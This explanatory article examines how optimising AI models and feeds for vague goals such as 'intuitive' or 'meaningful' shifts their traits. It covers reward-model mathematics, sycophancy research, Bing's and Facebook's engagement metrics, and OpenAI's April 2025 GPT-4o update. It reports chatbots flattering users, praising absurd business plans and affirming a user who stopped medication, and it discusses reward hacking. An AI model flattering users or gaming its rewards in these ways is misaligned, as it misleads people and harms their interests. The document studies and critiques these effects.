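# Unintended trait shifts from optimizing AI models for vague product goals such as intuitiveness

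## How a product goal becomes a training signal

In April 2025, OpenAI adjusted the personality of its language model GPT-4o to make it "feel more intuitive and effective" (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). Days later, the company withdrew the update because the model had begun to flatter its users. This raises the question of how training a model toward a harmless goal can produce a trait that nobody asked for.

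A product goal is a quality a company wants its product to have, described in ordinary words such as "intuitive", "warm" or "engaging". Developers can't measure such a goal directly, so they choose a proxy, a measurable quantity they hope rises and falls with the goal, and train the model to increase it. This training may also change the model's traits, which are stable tendencies in how it answers, such as how long its answers are, how readily it agrees and which words it favours. A change in a trait between two versions of a model is a trait shift, and it is unintended if the developers did not aim for it. Researchers have studied sycophancy the most, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests.

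### From the goal to a score

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated ChatGPT at the time. A chatbot begins as a model that predicts text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers written by people or older models. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a reward signal gives each one a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Any score can serve as a reward signal, and a vague goal like "intuitive" gets into the model mostly through these scores.

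Developers first have to choose a proxy for the goal, usually thumbs-up clicks, return visits or raters' choices. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit their training scores, treats the developers' true objective and the proxy as two functions of a prompt and an answer. It counts the proxy as faulty whenever it fails to rank answers in the same order as the true objective. By that standard, every proxy for "intuitive" is probably faulty, because it will misrank some answers. A thumbs-up, for example, records how an answer struck someone just after reading it, but not whether the advice worked out the following week.

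The company then collects preference data, which record which of two or more answers a person chose but not why. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) points out that a rater who shares a user's misconception will tend to favour the answer that repeats it. The paper also conjectures, but does not test, that feedback is most biased toward agreement when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as when a chatbot user clicks thumbs-up.

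People cannot score every answer a model writes during training, so developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard recipe, which rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

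P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The reward model learns its scores by minimising a loss, averaged over all the recorded choices for prompts x:

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer) )

If the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, the formula gives that choice a probability of 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the rejected answer scores one point higher instead, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores toward the correct order. When 55% of raters pick a flattering answer and 45% a frank one, the average loss is lowest when the flattering answer scores log(55/45), or about 0.2 points, higher. The slim majority for flattery thus gives it a fixed bonus, which the other 45% of raters make smaller but do not remove.

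### Mixing the scores: an invented example

Developers rarely train on a single reward signal. OpenAI lists several things it wants to reward: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The simplest way to combine such signals is a weighted sum:

R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)

Here y is an answer to prompt x, each r is one reward signal, and the weights w add up to one. OpenAI writes that "the set of reward signals, and their relative weighting, shapes the behavior." The weights determine how much accuracy a model may trade for a given amount of approval, and the product goal does not specify what that rate should be.

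In an example with invented numbers, a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan, and the model can give a frank or a flattering reply. The frank reply scores 0.8 on the main reward, which tracks quality, and 0.4 on user approval. The flattering reply scores 0.5 on the main reward and 0.9 on approval. If approval has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the frank reply totals 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering one 0.5 + 0.4w. The totals are equal at w = 0.375, and above that weight the flattering reply scores higher.

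How far the model moves depends on a second setting. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that training does not wander into answers on which the reward model is unreliable. Rafailov and colleagues write the objective as the average reward minus β times a standard measure of the distance between the two models (the Kullback-Leibler divergence), and they give the solution in closed form:

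new probability of y ∝ starting probability of y × e^(R(x, y) / β)

The ratio of this expression for the two replies shows that training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(reward gap / β). With β = 0.05, the invented example gives the following results.

| Weight on approval | Frank reply | Flattering reply | Odds of flattery, compared with the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.62 | × 0.30 |
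| 0.375 | 0.65 | 0.65 | × 1 |
| 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.68 | × 3.3 |

Raising the weight from 0.30 to 0.45 shifts the reward gap by 0.12, and e^(0.12/0.05) is about 11, so the odds of flattery rise about elevenfold. Suppose the starting model flattered one time in ten. Although approval is part of the reward in both cases, training would cut that rate to about 3% with the lower weight and raise it to about 27% with the higher one. Real training stops short of this ideal solution, so these figures indicate only the direction and rough size of the effect.

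Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, optimisation makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour goes together with high (exponentially weighted) reward among the starting model's own answers. When the optimisation is gentle, this reduces to comparing averages, so agreement with false beliefs becomes more common if answers that agree score higher on average than answers that correct them. Their formula also implies that the shift is largest where the starting model is undecided and close to zero where it already gives the same kind of answer nearly every time. Questions of taste and personal advice, where a model could go either way, are therefore more exposed than simple factual questions, such as what the capital of France is.

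Strong optimisation can also make a model favour answers it rarely gave before. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A spurious feature scores them 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. A reward that puts 60% of its weight on quality and 40% on the feature scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest reward. The starting model gives that answer only one time in fifty, so the reward still tracks quality on ordinary output, and a check of the reward model there would find no problem. Under the formula above, a drift penalty of 0.05 lets the worst answer grow from 2% to only about 5% of replies. With a penalty one-tenth as large, it grows to about 69%.

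### Testing and launch

A trained model then goes through checks that introduce more proxies. Offline evaluations run the model on fixed prompts before any user sees it. OpenAI says it treats these evaluations as a proxy for usefulness, but they can only catch traits that somebody thought to write prompts for. In expert hands-on testing, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", staff talk with the model and judge how it behaves. This can catch traits nobody planned to test for, but it depends on a few people's taste and on what they happen to talk about.

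Tests that use fixed prompts and a few days of conversation can also miss transfer, which is when a trained behaviour appears in situations where it was never rewarded. For example, a developer may reward encouragement in tutoring sessions and later find it in answers about medicine.

Next comes an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares what they do. OpenAI's tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, choices between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Such tests often rely on engagement metrics, such as counts of return visits, messages sent or reactions. A careful team adds guardrail metrics, which must not get worse regardless of the main metric. But if user approval was already in the reward, the A/B test measures it again. A model that has learned to get thumbs-ups will also get them in the test, so an unintended trait shift shows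 up as an improvement.

Finally, the company decides whether to launch. The main difficulty at this stage is weighing evidence in different forms, such as an A/B result with an error bar and a tester's remark in a meeting that the tone seems off. If the decision turns out badly, the company can change the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before every conversation), which alters behaviour within hours and without retraining. Removing the trait itself requires new training or a return to the older model.

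### Goodhart's law and three kinds of fault

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* repeats the popular version of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of rational agents, gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Height correlates with skill, but imperfectly, and the tallest candidates are seldom the best. The same work describes a worse form, in which optimisation pushes into a range where the old correlation no longer holds at all. This is harder to foresee because behaviour changes abruptly as the pressure rises.

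For product goals it is useful to ask where the fault sits, since the remedy depends on it.

Sometimes the proxy omits part of the goal. Even honest, attentive raters can't judge effects that appear only after they have given their ratings. OpenAI admitted to a similar problem in its first statement on the GPT-4o update, saying it had focused on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Better raters would not solve this, so the developer has to measure something else as well, and probably wait longer for the results.

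In other cases the proxy covers the right behavior, but the raters reward the wrong thing. They may prefer a confident falsehood because they cannot check it. The rater can also be a machine. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) asked a Claude model to write grading rubrics for vague values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate" users' views and marked down answers that challenged their position. The social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

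The team then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 20 such rubrics and, for comparison, on 20 that rewarded the opposite of each value. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained toward the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained toward the opposites. The gap grew throughout training, from 0.3 percentage points at step 10. For supportiveness alone, it reached 6 points. These effects are modest, and the researchers chose these values because they were likely to show an effect. With 20 values drawn at random, the effect went in both directions. The experiment still clearly demonstrates the first steps from a product goal to a trait shift, because no human rater was involved and nobody had asked for agreement.

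Training can also strengthen a trait merely because it is correlated with the one that raters reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this with answer length. Informative answers tend to be both good and long, so even when every rating is correct, a reward model may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. Agreement can increase in the same way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that when most users in a dataset are right, raters who choose agreeing answers are right too, yet the model may still learn that agreement itself is rewarded. The fix is to include enough examples in which the good answer is short or disagrees with the user.

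### Does approval favour agreement?

The invented example assumed that users like flattery. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) made the early case for this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of human comparisons gathered by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views, and a statistical model predicted the human choice from those labels. Its predictions were right for 71.3% of pairs not used to train it, about as good as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the chance of being chosen by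 more than about six percentage points, but optimisation can turn a small, consistent preference into a large change in a model's behaviour.

The same team used the reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, to score replies to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the error usually scored above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. This was a stress test, since the researchers had selected each sycophantic reply as the best of 4,096 attempts.

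The results of actual optimisation were mixed. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to tailor its feedback to what users liked and to repeat their mistakes. But when researchers drew up to 32 answers from another model and kept the highest-scoring one, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often.

Shapira and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many prompts containing a user's false belief, then scored the replies with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Selecting high-scoring answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Whether a product becomes more sycophantic overall would then depend a good deal on what its users talk about.

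All of this concerns beliefs that are true or false, but most flattery can't be checked against a fact. The main evidence on that kind of flattery comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). The researchers tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others on 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of people's conduct. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of 2,000 cases came from a Reddit forum where posters ask whether they behaved badly, and included only posts where the community had decided that they did. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. In one case, quoted by the Mountain View Voice, a group found no bins in a park and hung its rubbish on a tree. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable", while the favoured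 Reddit reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home.

Their experiments with people bear more directly on proxies. In three preregistered studies, 2,405 participants received either sycophantic or critical responses about a conflict. Some imagined themselves in a written dilemma, and 800 discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. Participants rated the sycophantic responses 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more likely to say they would come back to it. In the live chats, the sycophantic responses also made participants 25% surer they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The increase in certainty was larger in the imagined dilemmas. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical response apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who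 had read a sycophantic one.

So ratings and the wish to return, two of the most common proxies for a good product, were both higher for flattering responses, and the harm fell on a third party whom no product metric covers. Endorsement changed how right people felt and how ready they were to make peace, while a warm, human-sounding style made no significant difference to either. These results call for caution because the studies measured participants' stated intention to return but didn't track whether they did, and all participants lived in the United States. The studies also compared endorsement with disapproval, without a neutral condition, so part of the gap in ratings may reflect a dislike of being criticized.

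Newer work has weakened the simple account in which raters prefer agreement and training passes that preference on to the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded 41,783 items from three sets of human preference data and recorded whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one more often than the reverse, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which used annotators in five countries. Much of that preference came from cases where agreeing was reasonable. But when users made an unjustified moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against it. The pull toward flattery therefore seems to depend more on whom a company asks, and how,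 than on a constant of human nature. *ELEPHANT* (2025) found a similarly partial pattern in 1,404 requests for personal advice, where preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more hedged language but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, question whether preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. They used three tests to measure sycophancy after each training stage of three fully open models. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest late increase, 11.7 points on a test of agreement with users' opinions, came in one model from a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with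 checkable answers, which is a surprising source of deference. The models are small, however, and older assistants wrote many of the example answers they learned to imitate. Those assistants had been through preference training themselves, so human approval may have contributed indirectly to the sycophancy.

These findings are mostly about how a model first becomes sycophantic. A trait shift is a difference between two versions of a model, and a company can produce one by reweighting its rewards, whatever the trait's starting level. According to OpenAI, each of the five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year involved new post-training and often combined many small changes that staff had tested separately.

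## Engagement metrics before chatbots: a Bing fault and Facebook's news feed

Companies were choosing weights and acting on A/B tests long before they trained chatbots. A search engine or social feed has consistent tendencies in what it shows people, and these can shift much as a model's traits do. Two cases are unusually well documented. Microsoft's engineers published the first, and the second became public in 2021 through internal Facebook documents that former product manager Frances Haugen disclosed to US authorities.

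### The Bing fault

During an A/B test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a bug gave some users very poor search results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, report that these users made over 10% more queries each and brought in over 30% more revenue. Taken at face value, these results favored keeping the bug, because Microsoft's executives had set two main long-term goals for Bing: a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search.

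When people don't find what they want, they search again, which raises the number of queries. Bad results also make the ads next to them look more relevant by comparison, so people click on the ads instead. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere.

To find a better metric, they split the number of queries into three factors:

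queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users is no use in an A/B test, because the experimenters decide how many users see each version. Sessions per user should go up, since satisfied users come back more often. Queries per session should usually go down, because someone who finds the answer at once types only one query, but the number also falls when people give up. The engineers wanted to minimise it only where users had completed their task, and Bing had no good way to tell when they had.

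The total number of queries can be misleading. Suppose a user has ten sessions a month with two queries in each, or 20 queries in all. A fault that raises queries per session to 2.2 increases the total to 22, a gain of 10%. If the user then grows tired of Bing and comes back only nine times a month, the total drops to 19.8, slightly below where it started. A short test would probably detect the rise in queries per session but miss the later drop in sessions.

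Bing made sessions per user a key component of its main metric for experiments. Revenue could still count in a change's favour, but only if measures such as sessions per user did not worsen. These measures were an early example of guardrail metrics.

Sessions per user is still an engagement metric, based on the assumption that people return because they are satisfied. That is plausible for a search engine, which people visit with a task in mind and can easily swap for a rival. It is less plausible for products that people return to out of habit or because they enjoy being agreed with, as participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments did. Better metrics can also be harder to use. Kohavi and colleagues found that running a test for longer did not make the estimated effect more precise for several of Bing's key metrics.

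The bug was also easy to recognize, since anyone who looked at the search results could see that they were bad. If a team had made the results slightly worse through a change it believed in, the same metrics might have risen without anyone looking for a fault. Only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve, so the team would have welcomed a clear gain.

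### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a change to the News Feed, the personalised stream of posts where users spent most of their time on the site. The feed would now favour interaction between friends and family. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passively consuming videos and articles was worse for people's well-being, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. The company called its new goal "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, found a less publicised motive in internal memos. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

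Facebook had little more than a month to turn the goal into numbers. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN Business report from October 2021, the company asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. It also analysed experiments that gave some posts slightly more likes or comments, and used them to predict how many more posts people would write in response. The weights for "meaningful" therefore depended partly on how well each kind of feedback kept people posting, which was what the company needed to raise its falling metrics. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told CNN that the work looked quite limited, because the document did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

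The resulting points for the first half of 2018 were these:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 according to Metz, 30 according to Hagey and Horwitz |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

The two reports agree except on the RSVP. A comment was "significant" if it had at least about five different words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A stranger's comment still earned nine points, so a quarrel among ten strangers who each commented once earned 90. The published weights did not depend on what a comment said. A five-word insult earned as many points as a five-word condolence, so the score did not measure whether an interaction was meaningful.

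The change worked by most of Facebook's own metrics. Tests in August 2018 found that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz quotes an internal note from November 2019 saying that time spent looking at the News Feed rose during 2018, along with revenue. But when Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt that the quality of their feeds had declined.

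That autumn Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking favoured divisive posts. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying, which had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had a stake in the ranking, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of the year. But in November a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The researcher saw the pattern well beyond BuzzFeed after adding 13 other popular publishers and sites to the analysis. Other internal memos reported that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the formula rewarded heavily.

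The people writing the posts also adapted. In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative and blamed the algorithm. Spanish parties described being similarly trapped. Politicians have reason to blame an algorithm for their own attacks, so these accounts are weaker evidence than the company's click data, but they describe how a ranking formula can change what people write as well as what they see.

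In May 2018, a Facebook employee argued in a presentation called "Is Ranking Good?" that ranked feeds had made friendship on the site less meaningful. The employee said users could add people they hardly cared about, because the ranking would hide any dull posts. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, note that other employees disagreed in the comments. The presenter also conceded that use of the site dropped immediately wherever Facebook switched ranking off.

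Facebook's integrity team, which worked on content quality and trustworthiness, proposed several corrections. One was to reduce a boost for posts that people further along a chain of reshares were likely to share or comment on. Early tests showed that doing this for civic and health information helped limit the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led work on the problem, then proposed extending it. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the extension "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". This condition is an example of Goodhart's law, because it put MSI ahead of the healthier feed that MSI had been introduced to stand in for.

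### The weight of an angry face

The angry reaction shows most clearly how much a single weight can matter. Facebook had added five emoji reactions, including "love" and "angry", about two years before the MSI change. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post investigation, reports that from 2017 the ranking counted each emoji reaction as five likes. Facebook reasoned that a post had made a stronger impression if a user took the extra step of choosing an emoji. One employee warned that favouring "controversial" posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied that this was possible.

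The signal was ambiguous in the same way as Bing's queries. Zuckerberg once publicly encouraged a user to click "angry" to show dislike, but clicking it caused the ranking system to show similar posts more often. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that all the reactions had carried the same weight and that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" had far more influence on the feed. An internal document from 2020 supports this, counting 429 million angry reactions, 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes a week. At five points per reaction, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2% of the points from these three sources, so they can't have been the main influence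 on the feed as a whole. But Facebook ranked posts one at a time, and angry reactions were concentrated on the posts that caused trouble, so the weight could still have lifted those posts even if it had little effect on the average one.

Facebook lowered the weight in steps. In 2018 it cut the weight of every emoji reaction from five likes to four. In 2019 staff proposed giving different reactions different values, but the company dropped a worldwide version of the plan at the last minute. In 2020 it reduced every reaction to one and a half likes, after research found that users disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. It then set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Merrill and Oremus date this last step to September 2020, while Metz quotes an internal post that gives the planned date as around 1 October. According to a planning document from July 2020, staff had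 also consulted the communications department on whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable".

After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence but were just as active. If that is right, the weight had exposed users to more of this content for three years without increasing their activity. But Facebook changed other weights at about the same time. For example, it stopped counting single-character comments, which had each been worth 15 likes. The angry reaction may therefore not explain the whole effect.

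Facebook disputed the larger conclusions. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find some ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the integrity team's job was to track these down. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", since the ranking had already considered likes, comments and shares, and that the company had run three tests of the new scale before launch. In August 2021, Facebook announced it was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits.

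### Controlled studies of feeds

Stone's point is fair, and internal memos can't settle it. People choose whom to follow, and some follow angry accounts. To separate the ranking's effect from those choices, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited Twitter from outside the company in February 2023. For each of 806 American users they recruited, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told in advance which feed each came from.

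The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary among the chronological tweets.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and they made readers feel worse about their political opponents by 0.17 standard deviations. These effects are small to moderate. The last row of the table matters most for choosing a proxy. Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, but people who were asked directly barely preferred its selection and liked its political tweets less than the chronological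 ones.

Asking people what they want did not fully solve the problem either. When Milli and colleagues reordered each person's tweets by stated preference, anger and partisanship went down, mostly because the new feed dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the reader's opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's ranking, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

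More recent work suggests that replies in particular can pull a feed away from its users' values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values expressed in posts on X (formerly Twitter) with the stated values of 715 American users. The accounts people followed broadly matched their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the posts that the ranking promoted ran slightly against them, at −0.15. Likes and reposts went mainly to posts that fitted people's values. Replies fitted much less well, and Democrats tended to reply to posts that conflicted with their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement the team recorded, but code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. That is close to Facebook's ratio of 30 for a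 comment, and the flaw may be the same, since people often reply in order to object. The idea that replies explain the mismatch rests on fewer than a thousand engagement events from 149 people and still needs a causal test.

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on whether changing a feed also changes its readers, which found very little effect. Researchers switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content and more from moderate friends, but on both platforms they saw more political and more untrustworthy content. Over three months, their political polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly. According to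 the science news service Scimex, a companion experiment that removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6% and also lowered people's knowledge of the news, again with no significant effect on polarisation.

A chronological feed removes the whole ranking, including the parts that demote bad posts, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding engagement. The increase in untrustworthy content therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Facebook's memos, although it seems to. By the election, Facebook had also cut the angry reaction's weight to zero and reduced the boost for reshared civic and health posts, so the experiment compared no ranking with a ranking the company had already partly fixed. The companion study comes closer to testing what the memos described, and its result on untrustworthy sources is consistent with them.

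Whether attitudes change may also depend on whether the ranking is turned on or off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Turning the ranking off had no measurable effect on political attitudes, as Guess and colleagues had also found. Turning it on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations toward conservative positions. Some of them also began to follow conservative activists whom the ranking had shown them. People tend to keep following such accounts after the ranking is off, so an experiment that only turns a ranking off would miss this kind of effect. But neither switch changed how people felt about the opposing party, which counts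 against the strongest claims that ranking alone polarises its users.

None of these experiments measured what the Polish party described. Each one changed the feeds of a limited sample of users, in some cases a few thousand, while publishers kept writing for everyone else. If engagement ranking makes posts angrier over the years, the chronological feeds used for comparison contain those angrier posts too.

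### From choosing posts to writing answers

However heavily Facebook weighted anger, its feed could promote an angry post only if somebody had already written it. For the feed to change further, publishers and politicians had to notice what did well and write more of it. This took months, and some of them resisted. Reinforcement learning combines writing and selection in one system, because the model writes the answers that training then favours. In one training run, a chatbot can pick up a habit that publishers took a year to learn, without anybody deciding that it should.

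The fault is also harder to undo in a chatbot. When Facebook set a weight to zero, the ranking could change the next time somebody opened the site, even if publishers took longer to change their habits. Changing a chatbot's reward weights has no effect on a model already in use. Trained behavior can also transfer to conversations in which no user clicked on anything, whereas a feed weight affects only that feed.

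Outside researchers also lack a neutral baseline for chatbots. Milli and colleagues could compare Twitter's ranking with a plain list of recent tweets, which requires no judgement about quality. A model without post-training isn't an assistant, so the usual comparison is with the previous version, whose traits came from earlier rewards.

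## The GPT-4o update meant to feel more intuitive (April 2025)

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and after its launch in May 2024 OpenAI replaced it several times with new versions under the same name. The company often found it hard to say what had changed. In August 2024 it announced a version that did better on a proxy, in that users tended to prefer it, but it could not list the traits that had changed. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company was still working out how to measure and describe such differences in behaviour.

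OpenAI used the word "intuitive" in two announcements in spring 2025. In the first, on 27 March, it wrote that GPT-4o "now feels more intuitive, creative, and collaborative". Much of that update concerned skills that are easy to test, such as writing code that runs and following instructions with several parts. OpenAI listed the rest as "fuzzy" improvements. Early testers thought the model had become better at understanding what they wanted but hadn't said, especially in creative work. Its answers were also a little shorter, with fewer headings and emojis, although an update in January had made it use emojis more.

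On 25 April, OpenAI announced that it had changed when the model saves memories, the notes about a user that ChatGPT carries into later conversations. The new version was also better at science and mathematics, more proactive, and better at "guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". OpenAI thought these changes made the model "feel more intuitive and effective". In March, "intuitive" had mostly meant understanding unstated wishes, but in April it seems to have meant taking the initiative. A flattering model can appear to do both, because people who share a plan often hope for praise, and an eager reply keeps the conversation going.

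According to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), OpenAI claimed the update had better "vibes" and a better intuition for users' needs, but published no new benchmark scores because such improvements are hard to quantify. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design at OpenAI, called it "super engaging".

### How HH beat the other versions

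The fullest account of how OpenAI chose this version is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. The decision was controversial, and some colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used it. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

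For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, meant to improve science, coding and less well-defined traits such as intuition. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety and compared them in an A/B test. A version known internally as HH stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

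Choosing one model from many candidates is itself a mild form of optimisation. A choice based partly on how often users return would favour any trait that brings them back, even if no candidate had been trained to increase return visits.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH its vibe check and reported that it felt off. The model was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI launched HH anyway. It later said it had weighed positive evaluations and A/B test results against the testers' subjective impressions, and that launching had been "the wrong call".

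### From launch to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, GPT-4o said it had potential. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, cited a Reddit user who proposed selling excrement on a stick. GPT-4o called the plan "genius" and encouraged the user to invest $30,000. A more worrying example, cited in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), involved a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking the truth so clearly.

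Many of these people were baiting the model, and the most absurd replies spread furthest. The examples show that HH could produce such answers, but not how often it did in ordinary use. The people in the A/B test had liked HH, and many others may have kept liking it while the most vocal users protested.

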